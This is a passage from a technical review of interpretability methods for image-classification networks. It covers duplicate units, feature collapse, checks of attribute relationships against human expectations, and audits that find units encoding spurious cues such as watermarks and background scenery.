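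They trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard and calculated the gain g, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 40 redundant ones and a layer of 200 has 90. Then g is 90 / 40 = 2.25, so the number of redundant units has grown faster than the width. The wider layer also has more useful units, 110 compared with 60.

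The gain exceeded 2 in nearly all the experiments, but the numbers of prunable and redundant units did not always grow at the same rate. In ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew about as fast as the network. The growth in redundant units is less remarkable than it sounds, because the expected gain in an untrained network is exactly 2. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, changing only the variance of the random starting weights changed the relative numbers of prunable and redundant units. Learning rate and batch size made no visible difference, and penalties on large weights, dropout and altered training images had only modest effects.

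Both kinds of unit also appeared in networks trained on randomly labelled images, which can only be memorised, so their presence does not show that a network has learned something general. They also did not clearly make wide networks harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues compared synthesised images for units in narrow and wide networks, using the difference between neighbouring pixels as a rough measure of how hard the images are to read, and found no consistent trend across layers.

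### Feature collapse in ConvNeXt

Duplication can affect most of a layer at once. The first ConvNeXt worked well with supervised training on labelled images. *ConvNeXt V2* (2023) reports that when the original network was instead trained to reconstruct images with large parts masked, its features collapsed in the layers that expand the number of channels within each block. *BenthicDINO* (2026), which adapts ConvNeXt V2 for sonar images of the seabed, describes the symptoms as dead or saturated feature maps and channels with redundant activations.

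The developers' remedy was global response normalization. It computes the overall strength of each channel's feature map (the square root of the sum of its squared activations), divides that by the average strength across channels, and multiplies the map by the result. With two channels of strengths 3 and 1, the average is 2, so the first map is multiplied by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. Each channel's output therefore depends on how strong its response is relative to the others'. The change helped most with masked training, and the same architecture had not needed it under supervised training. An examiner who finds no collapse in one network therefore cannot infer that another with the same architecture, trained differently, is also free of it.

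A quick check for collapse is to look at all of a layer's feature maps for one image. If many are blank, uniformly bright or nearly the same, correlations between channels over a few hundred images will show whether the problem is general.

### Measuring duplicates by meaning

SemanticLens measures the redundancy of a set of m units by finding each unit's closest match and averaging the similarities:

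redundancy = (1/m) Σₖ max s(θₖ, θⱼ), where the maximum is over all j other than k

Here θ is a unit's semantic embedding and s is the cosine similarity. Suppose units A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.5. The closest match is 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C, so redundancy is 2.3 / 3, or about 0.77.

The score does not measure how many copies each unit has. A layer of 1,000 units in 500 close pairs can score the same as one in which all 1,000 are alike, although the first contains about 500 distinct concepts and the second only one. Counting how many other units each unit resembles above some similarity threshold distinguishes the two.

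Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy among the 2,048 units in ResNet-101's last layer before the classifier than among the 512 in ResNet-18's corresponding layer. They expected this, since a wider layer has room for copies that could make the network more robust. But part of the difference may come from the formula, because adding units to a set can raise a unit's similarity to its closest match but never lower it. Wide layers therefore tend to score higher even without more copying. Comparing ResNet-18's 512 units with random samples of 512 from ResNet-101 would remove this effect.

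They also studied training choices, using small networks trained on 26 ImageNet classes. Dropout switched off a random 40% of units at each training step so that the network could not depend on a few. The sparsity penalty added 80 times the average size of the non-zero activations to the quantity that training minimises. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, without and with each change.

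| Network | Change | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Dropout | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Dropout | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | Dropout | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | Dropout | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | Sparsity penalty | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
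| ResNet-50 | Sparsity penalty | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | Sparsity penalty | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | Sparsity penalty | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Dropout hardly affected the ResNets. In both VGG networks it made units easier to interpret and more redundant, which makes sense if duplicates compensate for units that are switched off during training. One unit responded to both feathers and sunsets without dropout, while its closest counterpart after training with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

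RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that dropout had the opposite effect on weights. In their fully connected layer of 1,000 units, the number of distinct groups rose from 356 without dropout to 384 with the strongest dropout, so there were slightly fewer duplicates. Both the networks and the tests differed, and dropout could plausibly produce units that detect the same thing through different weights.

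The sparsity penalty made units clearer in all four networks and lowered redundancy in three, in two of them by a large margin. In the fourth, VGG-13 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training), redundancy rose although mixing fell. Some of the reductions may have occurred simply because fewer units were left to compare, which would make the closest matches less close. Dreyer and colleagues exclude units that never contribute much to a prediction, and a strong penalty may switch many units off. The number of active units is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

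Redundancy was higher in all four networks when they had the easier task of only distinguishing animals from objects, for example 95.0 instead of 83.6 in ResNet-34. This resembles the increase in near-zero kernels that Gavrikov and Keuper found in networks too large for their task. In VGG-13 with batch normalisation, longer training reduced redundancy from 82.0 after about 40 passes through the data to 76.7 after 400. RoyChowdhury and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the weights of a fully connected network, where groups of filters became alike at the first sharp drop in error and then gradually grew apart. Many close duplicates may therefore be a sign that training stopped early.

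### Redundancy that varies with the image

All of these measures give one value per pair or layer, but two channels can be interchangeable in one part of an image and different in another. *HASTE* (Meiner, Mehnert and Condurache, 2026) uses this to speed up trained CNNs without retraining. For 3×3 kernels, it divides each feature map into overlapping 5×5 patches and looks for similar channels in each patch separately.

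Comparing all pairs of channels would take too long, so the method uses random planes. It flattens each channel's patch into a vector of 25 numbers and records which side of each of L planes the vector lies on. Channels with the same record form a group. For two vectors at an angle θ, the probability of this is

p = (1 − θ/π)ᴸ

With 14 planes, channels 10° apart end up in the same group 45% of the time, and channels 60° apart only 0.3% of the time. The method then replaces the channels in a group with their average X̄ and adds up the kernels that read them:

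F₁ · X₁ + F₂ · X₂ ≈ (F₁ + F₂) · X̄

The original filters remain available for the next patch. In one image, a ResNet-18 needed only 24 of 64 channels for a patch of plain background, but 54 for a patch with more complex texture. A correlation calculated over whole images, most of which may be background, could therefore make channels look like duplicates when they differ on the object. One can check for this by calculating the correlation separately for positions on and off the object.

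Meiner and colleagues do not retrain after compression, so their results are better evidence of real duplication than accuracy after pruning and retraining. They compressed a CIFAR-10-trained ResNet-34 by about 50% in several ways. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.5% when they merged similar channels patch by patch, to 80.0% when they removed the weakest channels in each patch, and to 48.4% when they removed the weakest channels from the whole map.

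With a loss of 1.25 percentage points of accuracy, the method saved just over 46% of ResNet-34's arithmetic on CIFAR-10 but only 19% on ImageNet, partly because it left more of the early layers unchanged on ImageNet. Savings on ImageNet were larger in wider networks, up to 31.5% in a wide 101-layer ResNet. In MobileNetV2, which was designed to be small, the method saved only 7.8% on CIFAR-10, and even that lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. These figures understate the redundancy in networks with many 1×1 layers, because the search for similar channels offsets much of the saving from merging them.

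### Wasted capacity or protection

*Exploiting the Redundancy in Convolutional Filters for Parameter Reduction* (2021) argues that duplicate filters are wasteful. Training tends to make filters correlated, and correlated filters span a smaller space of features than the same number of independent ones could. The best evidence that this lowers accuracy comes from *RePr*, a training method that repeatedly removes the filters that overlap most with others, trains the rest for a while, and then restores the removed ones. The final network has less overlap and does better on new images, especially if it is small. Removing and restoring filters may also help in other ways, so reduced overlap may not account for the whole gain.

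Other findings suggest that redundancy can be useful. Doimo and colleagues found that averaging over noisy copies lowers test error in wide networks, and Meyes and colleagues found that units can compensate for each other's loss. Redundancy also increases under dropout, which fits this view because dropout favors networks with spare units. But none of these experiments shows that duplicates protect a network against blurred, unusual or deliberately altered images, which is different from protecting it against deleted units.

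Network width probably explains much of the disagreement. In a small network, duplicates are worth treating as a flaw because each one takes the place of a feature the network could have used. A network several times wider than its task requires may not need the capacity that removing duplicates would free, so they matter mainly if memory or speed is limited. In either case, an examiner should record duplicates before any ablation, because a duplicate can hide the effect of removing a unit.

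## Comparing the network's internal relationships with known ones

If a network uses the same features as evidence for two unrelated attributes, such as smiling and black hair, it is likely to make mistakes on faces that have only one of them. This is more serious than having two units that detect the same thing, which may only waste capacity. Zhang and colleagues, whose network scored lipstick without relying on the mouth, look for such mistakes by comparing relationships inside the network with relationships that people consider correct. Their method needs the training images but no test set. It can also reveal a shared cue that nobody suspected, whereas a text search for misleading units requires someone to name the cue first.

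### From attribute scores to relationships

The method applies to networks that output a score for each of several attributes. It starts from the feature maps of one convolutional layer, written as a single long vector x, and has five steps:

1. For one image, write the score of attribute i as a linear function of the activations, Yᵢ = νᵢ · x + βᵢ. The weights νᵢ are the gradients of the score with respect to the activations, and βᵢ is a constant that makes up the difference. In a network with ReLUs, this function also holds for small changes to the activations.
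2. Select the few activations that matter for the attribute. A mask ρᵢ, made of ones and zeros and the same for every image, keeps some of the weights and sets the rest to zero, which gives vᵢ. A greedy search looks for the mask that minimises the average of (Yᵢ − vᵢ · x − βᵢ)² plus λ times the number of activations kept.
3. Calculate the cosine between the weights of two attributes, ϖᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|).
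4. Repeat this for every training image that has at least one of the two attributes, and collect the cosines in a distribution Q.
5. Compare Q with a distribution P that represents the relationship people expect.

Suppose a layer has only four activations, one each for the mouth, nose, hair and background. In one image, their weights are 4, 3, 0 and 0.1 for "smiling" and 0, 3, 4 and 0.1 for "black hair". If the background activation is about 1, leaving it out changes each score by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the squared error, so the mask drops it if λ is greater than 0.01. The cosine of the remaining weights is

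(4 × 0 + 3 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.36

The whole overlap comes from the nose, which is poor evidence for either attribute.

To obtain P, people sort pairs of attributes into types such as "not related" or "definitely negative". For each type, Zhang and colleagues then define a normal distribution from the mean μ and spread of the cosines of all its pairs. The expected cosine for a pair is therefore calculated from the network's own cosines, and people decide only what type of relationship the pair should have.

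The difference between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = ∫ P(ϖ) log (P(ϖ) / Q(ϖ)) dϖ

where the integral runs from −1 to 1. It is zero if P and Q are identical. If both are normal with the same standard deviation s and their means differ by d, it is approximately d² / 2s². An attribute's overall bias is the average divergence of its labelled pairs. By this measure, lipstick and double chin were among the four most biased attributes, although the network's error on both was below average.

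The divergence can be high even when a relationship is correct. P pools many pairs, so it is often wider than the distribution for any single pair. If both have the same mean but P has a standard deviation of 0.2 and Q one of 0.1, the divergence is 0.81. With equal standard deviations of 0.2, the means would have to differ by about 0.25 to produce the same value. Interpreting a high divergence therefore also requires comparing the means.

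### Blind spots and failure modes

Zhang and colleagues classify a pair with a high divergence only if its mean cosine differs from μ by more than 0.2. If the mean cosine is itself within 0.2 of zero, the pair is a relational blind spot, meaning that the network has not encoded a relationship it should have. If the mean is further from zero, the pair is a failure mode, meaning that the network has encoded a relationship that conflicts with the expected one. Two invented cases show the difference:

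| Pair | Expected mean | Observed mean | Difference | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and black hair | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Failure mode |
| Bangs and wearing a hat | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.25 | Relational blind spot |

With standard deviations of 0.2 throughout, the divergences would be 1.53 and 0.78.

The thresholds can also give a misleading diagnosis. A pair with an expected mean of 0.6 and an observed mean of 0.3 counts as a failure mode, although the network encodes the right relationship, just too weakly.

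The method also uses a failure mode to predict which images the network will get wrong. If the network wrongly links smiling with black hair, the images at risk are those with only one of these attributes. The method predicts that errors will be more common in whichever of the two groups is rarer in the training set. If the set has 60,000 smiling faces without black hair and 20,000 unsmiling faces with black hair, the unsmiling faces with black hair are the rarer group.

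### Results on faces and scenes

Zhang and colleagues trained one AlexNet on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and another on the SUN Attribute database, which has about 14,000 photographs of scenes. They used all 40 attributes of CelebA but only 24 of the 102 in SUN, because most of the others appear in very few images. Of the 597 pairs they labelled for CelebA, 549 were "not related", 18 "probably positive", 21 "probably negative" and 9 "definitely negative". For SUN, they labelled 83 pairs as positive and 63 as negative.

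The CelebA network had five relational blind spots. It had not encoded the expected negative relationships between bangs and wearing a hat or between a chubby face and an oval one. It also lacked the expected positive relationships between "attractive" and earrings, necklaces and neckties. It is doubtful whether the last three are flaws. Few people would object to a network that doesn't use neckties to predict attractiveness, and Zhang and colleagues had cropped the photographs to the face, which may have removed many of the neckties and necklaces.

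In SUN, the ten strongest blind spots had divergences between 0.75 and 1.05. The missing negative relationship between foliage and "man-made" was at the top of the list. Zhang and colleagues explain that vegetation and man-made objects appear together in many of the training images, and recommend adding images that contain only one of them.

They tested the failure modes by measuring accuracy on test images with the predicted combination of attributes. They compared this with accuracy on all images with the relevant label for one attribute, regardless of the other. A baseline method used only the labels in the training set. For each pair of attributes, it took the rarest combination of labels as the failure mode and ranked the pairs by the entropy of their label combinations.

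| Failure modes tested | Drop in accuracy, relationship method | Drop in accuracy, label baseline | Accuracy on failure modes, relationship method | Accuracy on failure modes, label baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 33.59 points | 13.73 points | 40.22% | 60.37% |
| CelebA, top 10 | 25.85 points | 10.37 points | 46.43% | 58.85% |
| CelebA, top 25 | 17.83 points | 8.45 points | 49.23% | 59.79% |
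| SUN, top 40 | 29.68 points | 27.47 points | 38.98% | 35.89% |
| SUN, top 50 | 26.87 points | 23.67 points | 38.86% | 35.62% |

For the top five on CelebA, the network was less accurate than random guessing, which would give an accuracy of 50% because each attribute is either present or absent.

On SUN, the advantage almost disappeared. The baseline found images with lower accuracy, and the relationship method produced larger drops only because accuracy on its comparison images was higher. One reason may be that 40 failure modes are more than a quarter of the 146 labelled pairs, so a better ranking can make little difference. Another may be that the mask selects the same positions in every image. This suits cropped faces, where the mouth is always in about the same place, but trees and buildings can be anywhere in a scene.

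The baseline may also have been weak. Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs with the "top" entropies. Entropy is highest when all the combinations are equally common, so if "top" means highest, the baseline favoured the most balanced pairs. Starting with the least balanced pairs might have made it stronger.

Label counts alone may not predict a network's errors, because a network can learn different features from the same labels. Suppose 90% of people with hats are smiling, but only half of those without hats are. If the network learns what images with hats have in common, it may also learn the smile. If it instead learns what images without hats have in common, the imbalance has no such effect. Only an examination of the network can show which of these it learned.

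To check whether the divergence changes with a known bias, Zhang and colleagues trained 70 more networks on altered data. They chose ten random pairs of attributes from each dataset and removed a share τ of the images in which only one attribute of the pair was present. At τ = 1, every remaining image had both attributes or neither, so a network could use the same evidence for both without making any training errors. The 40 CelebA networks were trained with τ values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the 30 SUN networks with 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

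The divergence usually fell as the missing images were added back, but its size varied greatly between pairs of attributes. A small bias between heavy make-up and a pointy nose led to a very large divergence, while a small bias between "male" and an oval face had little effect. These results support the measure, since the source of the bias was known. A stricter test would check whether the altered pair stands out from all the other pairs in the same network.

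### Weaknesses of the test

The expected cosines come from the network being examined, on the assumption that it has learned most pairs well. This can fail badly for a type with few pairs, such as the nine "definitely negative" ones. Suppose a well-learned pair of this type has a cosine of −0.5, but the network has learned only three of the nine, and the other six have cosines of 0. The six flawed pairs then differ from the mean μ of −0.17 by 0.17 and pass, while the three good pairs differ by 0.33 and count as failure modes. Taking μ from several networks trained on balanced data would reduce this risk.

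The labels are a second source of error. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels do little harm because each attribute has many relationships. In CelebA, an attribute has about 30 labelled pairs on average, so one wrong label affects only about a thirtieth of the attribute's overall score. A wrong label matters more for an individual blind spot or failure mode, because each depends on a single label.

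Some pairs have no clearly correct label. A necktie is directly related to "male" but only indirectly to a moustache, since neckties and moustaches are on different parts of the body. Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling necktie and moustache as unrelated to test whether the network uses one as evidence for the other, labelling them as positively related if that use is acceptable, or leaving the pair out.

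They also made the diagnosis in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, whose maps have the highest resolution and so show most precisely where the evidence is. First-layer filters detect little more than edges and colours, but the gradients pass through the whole network and so reflect what later layers do with those edges. However, the cosine in this layer depends heavily on position. Two unrelated attributes of the mouth may overlap because both use edges around the lips, and two closely related attributes in different parts of the face may have a cosine near zero.

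The cosines also depend on λ. A larger λ makes the masks smaller, which tends to reduce overlap and create apparent blind spots, because the cosine is exactly zero when the masks of two attributes have no activation in common. The threshold of 0.2 is therefore not meaningful for another network or layer unless the examiner checks how the cosines change with λ.

### Relationships between concept vectors

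Zhang and colleagues' method can compare only attributes for which the network has an output. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) remove this restriction. To find the CAV for stripes, for example, one collects images with and without stripes, records a layer's activations for both groups, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights are the CAV. The cosine between two CAVs measures how closely the layer associates the two concepts.

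*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) tested this on artificial images of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common in the training data, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the two CAVs was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two were almost as similar as different CAVs for the same concept. Colours that exclude each other often had negative cosines. These results agree with the biased CelebA and SUN experiments, and the true relationships in this dataset were known exactly.

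However, an association between two CAVs does not show that the network relies on both concepts. In a standard test on the second dataset, "red" appeared to make the network more likely to recognise striped triangles. But the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not need the colour. "Red" appeared important because its CAV overlapped with the one for "triangle".

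The choice of layer also affects the result. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tests on one late layer indicated that stripes support the classes "tiger" and "leopard", but tests on earlier layers did not, even though stripes were easy to detect in all of these layers. Nicolson and colleagues advise examining several layers and checking that expected relationships hold. In a network for skin lesions, for example, the CAVs for regular and irregular streaks should point in clearly different directions. Their advice suggests that a diagnosis based only on the first layer, like that of Zhang and colleagues, needs to be repeated in later layers.

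In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) returned to CelebA with two newer networks, VGG16 and ResNet18. They calculated CAVs in the last convolutional layer for the 40 attributes and found that the cosines between these CAVs largely matched how often the attributes occur together. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had similar CAVs, while those for "moustache" and "make-up" pointed in opposite directions.

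They then made the CAVs perpendicular without changing the network. The cosines fell almost to zero, but the adjusted CAVs separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. Several directions can therefore represent the same concept about equally well, and the cosine between two concepts depends partly on how one calculates the CAVs. The gradients in Zhang and colleagues' method are less arbitrary, since the network and the image fully determine them before the method applies the mask.

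The images used to calculate a CAV can make two concepts appear related even if the network has not learned that relationship. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG-16 to classify skin lesions using images without any artificial microscope lens. They then examined it with images in which such a lens appeared mostly on melanomas. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier trained on the activations attributed up to 12% of the total concept importance to the lens, although the network could not have learned to rely on it. Images in which the two concepts occur independently would avoid this error, but they are hard to find for pairs such as beards and neckties.

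Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, and assigns variation shared by several concepts to the one that contributes most. For the same network, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. When the researchers trained other networks on data with the lens on up to 90% of melanomas, its share of the variation in the final output rose to 43%. ICON also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains, and a large remainder can mean that an important concept is missing. ICON measures the importance of individual concepts but doesn't test whether two of them have the right relationship.

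CAVs may also be too unstable for comparisons between individual pairs. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, repeated training from different random starting weights and compared each concept's three nearest neighbours. On photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, the neighbours often changed. The CAVs also reproduced known relationships less well than simple counts of which attributes occur together. Raman and colleagues treat those counts as the correct answer, while Zhang and colleagues treat them as a possible source of error. A network could therefore score well on Raman and colleagues' test because it had learned the bias that Zhang and colleagues' test is meant to find.

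### Comparisons with human hierarchies

One can also use an existing hierarchy of concepts instead of labelling pairs. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) added broader categories to the class names given to CLIP, for example "animal, pet, cat" instead of "cat". If CLIP's relationships agreed with the hierarchy, the additions should lower accuracy only slightly. With categories from WordNet, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 31% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and from 95% to 52% for a much larger vision transformer.

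CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose added categories included technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", so it may have lacked the vocabulary rather than the relationship. Keser and colleagues extracted a hierarchy from CLIP by grouping similar class names, and this hierarchy also changed with the wording. For the ResNet-50 version, classifying images with the hierarchy was 46% accurate with bare class names and 67% accurate with "a photo of a" before each name.

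*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) examines which classes a network confuses, without using text. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories, and adding up the probabilities within each category shows whether the network's uncertainty follows this grouping. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If all three are trees, the category "tree" has a probability of 1 and no uncertainty remains between categories. If they are an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, the uncertainty stays the same because each class belongs to a different category.

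In a ResNet with 20 layers, 74% of the uncertainty about images of people disappeared at the level of the category "people". Over the whole test set, the network was confident of a class or a category in nearly half of its decisions, but these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Most mistakes therefore involved confusion between categories. The test uses only the network's outputs, so it cannot identify which layer or features are responsible.

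Some of the disagreements came from how the hierarchy groups classes. Each CIFAR-100 category has exactly five classes, so the dataset splits vehicles arbitrarily into two groups. It also separates sharks from whales and dolphins, which is biologically correct but a subtle distinction in 32×32-pixel images. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the stated relationship as well as the network.

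A network's internal relationships can also be compared with human judgements of similarity, which don't require a fixed hierarchy. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) compares networks with people who pick the odd one out of three images. The networks represent similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, fairly well, but they represent broad relationships, such as dogs and fish both being animals, less consistently.

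### Repeating the test on current networks

None of these later studies repeated Zhang and colleagues' test on a newer network. Erogullari and colleagues used the same face dataset, but trained their networks only to recognise blond hair and compared the results with label counts instead of human judgements. Nicolson and colleagues examined ResNet-50, but with CAVs instead of the gradients of attribute scores. A survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), notes more generally that researchers have paid little attention to the relationships that different kinds of concept representation imply.

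The original method would transfer easily to ResNet-50, which also uses ReLUs. ConvNeXt has a smooth activation function, so the linear function in step 1 would be only an approximation once the activations change. The calculation is practical for both networks because it needs one gradient per attribute and image. With 5,000 CelebA images and 40 attributes, that would be 200,000 gradient calculations per layer if each layer were handled separately, but a single backward pass can compute the gradients for several layers. The 597 labelled pairs could be reused, although the expected cosines would have to be recalculated for each network and layer.

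## Finding units that encode watermarks, backgrounds and other misleading cues

A test of relationships between attributes covers only the attributes that someone has labelled. ImageNet has no category for watermarks, yet several networks trained on it have units that detect them. Such a unit can have high clarity, a low polysemanticity score and an accurate one-word label, so tests for mixed units would not flag it. It becomes a flaw when the network uses it as evidence for a class. For example, unit 1454 in ResNet50v2 responds to people with dark skin, and Dreyer and colleagues found that the network uses it to recognise steel drums. A photograph of a steel drum with a light-skinned player, or with no player, lacks that evidence.

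Whether a cue is misleading depends on the class. Wheels are good evidence for a sports car but not for an ox, so an examiner has to check each class separately.

### Auditing a class with two lists

SemanticLens compares a network's units with a list of valid concepts for the class and a list of spurious ones:

1. Write both lists as short texts, such as "curved horns" and "palm tree", and embed them. Example images also work.
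2. For each unit, calculate its alignment with every concept, as in the text search described earlier. Keep the highest value from each list, a_valid and a_spur.
3. Calculate each unit's share of the evidence for the class with Concept Relevance Propagation, and set aside the units that never contribute much.
4. Sort the remaining units by their two alignment scores, and look at the examples of any unit that matches neither list.

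Suppose a unit's best match among the valid concepts is "curved horns" (a_valid = −0.01) and its best match among the spurious ones is "palm tree" (a_spur = 0.07). If the unit also supplies a tenth of the evidence for "Ox" in some photographs, it should be among the first units inspected. Ideally, every relevant unit would have a positive a_valid and a negative a_spur, but both can be positive if, for example, a unit's patches show brown fur against dry grass.

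Step 4 gives this method its main advantage over concept activation vectors, which can only be used to test concepts someone has named. If a relevant unit matches neither list, the lists are incomplete.

### Oxen, carts and palm trees

For the ImageNet class "Ox", Dreyer and colleagues used 16 valid concepts, including hooves and a wide muzzle, and 19 spurious ones, including savanna, mud and carts. They examined the last convolutional layer of ResNet50v2 and ignored units whose share of the relevance never reached 2.8% on the test images. They found three of the spurious concepts by inspecting units that matched none of their earlier descriptions. These units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which all appear with oxen in the ImageNet photographs. For example, farmers use oxen to plough, and some of the pictures have a copyright notice across them.

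The network also used these units for other classes: the palm-tree unit for "thatch" and "swimming trunks", the unit that detects Indian people for "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the watermark unit for "safe" and "bulletproof vest". The paper numbers the unit that detects Indian people 179, but elsewhere describes unit 179 of the same layer as a detector of long-furred animals on grass. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the unit responds to both.

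To test whether the cues affect the output, Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures that contained the cues but no ox. They compared the network's "Ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. It is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they do not separate them at all.

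With a single cue (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart), the AUC was above 0.98. With all three in one picture, it fell to 0.91, so in about 9% of comparisons the picture without an ox scored higher. "Ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for over half of these pictures. Testing only one cue at a time would have made the cues seem hardly to matter.

An audit of VGG-16 found that its relevant units also encoded carts and savanna, but not palm trees. If the audit is right, the two networks should react similarly to a person pulling a cart across a savanna, and ResNet50v2 should react more strongly than VGG-16 if palm trees replace the savanna. Tests with generated pictures confirmed both predictions. The AUC was below 0.9 for both networks with the savanna, and ResNet50v2 reacted much more than VGG-16 with the palm trees. This is better evidence for the audit than the "Ox"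 scores of one network, because it confirms a predicted difference between two networks.

The exact figures are less certain. The ox pictures were photographs and the others were generated, so a difference in style may have helped to separate them. Real photographs of carts under palm trees could be harder to tell from oxen. Being among the top five is a lenient criterion, because ImageNet has no category for palm trees and few for people, so the network has to assign the probability to other categories.

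One unit in ResNet50v2 supplied up to 60.8% of the relevance for "Ox", compared with a maximum of 8.0% in VGG-16. These are the highest values on any test image, so they don't show whether a unit dominates one odd photograph or all of them. Reporting the average or median share as well would distinguish the two cases.

### The other 26 classes

Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit of ResNet50v2 to 26 more ImageNet classes, from zebras to soap dispensers, using about 15 valid concepts for most classes. Every class had at least one relevant unit that matched no valid concept. The network used snow as evidence for "shovel" and children as evidence for "screwdriver".

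The criterion is strict, however, because a class fails if even one relevant unit falls outside its list, and fifteen phrases cannot cover every legitimate sign of a shovel. These classes also had no list of spurious concepts, so an unmatched unit could encode a misleading cue, a mixture, or a valid concept missing from the list. Some lists count scenery as valid, such as "running through snow" for the red fox and "open water view" for a pier. The individual units are therefore more informative than the count of 26 out of 26.

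A network can have low alignment without relying on misleading cues. VGG-16 matched valid concepts less well than the larger ResNets, but many of its unmatched units were mixed or encoded something abstract, such as a silvery texture.

### Units unlike the rest of their layer

An examiner who has no list can look for units that have little in common with their neighbours. Written characters look unlike the animals and objects in ImageNet, so a unit that detects them should stand out. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, developed a method for finding such units without any photographs:

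1. Synthesise several images that strongly activate each unit.
2. Run each unit's images through the network and record the average activation of every unit in the layer. This gives one vector r per unit.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of units, d = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2).
4. Flag the units with the highest local outlier factor, which is large when a unit's surroundings are emptier than those of its nearest neighbours.

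Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C. The images for A produce average activations of 4, 3 and 0 in the three units, in that order. Those for B produce 3, 4 and 0, and those for C produce 0, 0 and 5. The vectors for A and B have a cosine of 0.96, so their distance is 0.14. C is the outlier, at a distance of 0.71 from both.

Synthesised images help when the training data are secret. For example, one unit in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no pictures of it, so the unit's strongest ImageNet examples suggest something else. However, synthesised images would be useless for the manipulated networks of Geirhos and colleagues, described earlier.

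Bykov and colleagues applied the method to four networks:

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | Misleading or unusual cues among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 5 (the paper lists 6) | One unit for Chinese characters |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | Four units for Chinese characters |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,024 | 10 | One unit for Chinese characters |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 6 | One unit for white backgrounds |

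Most flagged units had no clear flaw. In CLIP, the other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. Flagging is still useful because inspecting a dozen units is far quicker than inspecting a thousand.

To confirm the finding in ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet photographs and added seven random Chinese characters to a copy of each. Unit 154 separated the altered copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Several of its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters, although the outlier test had not flagged them. The whole network often classified the images synthesised for this group as "carton", "apron" or "broom". It had apparently learned to associate the characters with these products.

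The method can leave neighbours like these unflagged because units that detect the same cue are close to one another, and the more of them a layer has, the less each one looks like an outlier. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a cue that many units encode. It therefore makes sense to inspect the neighbours of every confirmed unit, and to repeat the search with a larger share of units flagged. In DenseNet-121, the method flagged a unit for Latin letters only when the share rose from 1% to 3.5%.

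That unit also survived further training on chest X-rays, which changed all the network's weights. Its AUC for detecting inserted Latin text was 0.84 before this training and 0.81 after. X-rays often have letters printed on them. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a study of networks for detecting COVID-19 in which the regions that most influenced the diagnosis often lay outside the lungs and sometimes overlapped with text. The surviving unit is a good reason to check whether the retrained DenseNet used letters in its diagnoses, though it does not prove that it did.

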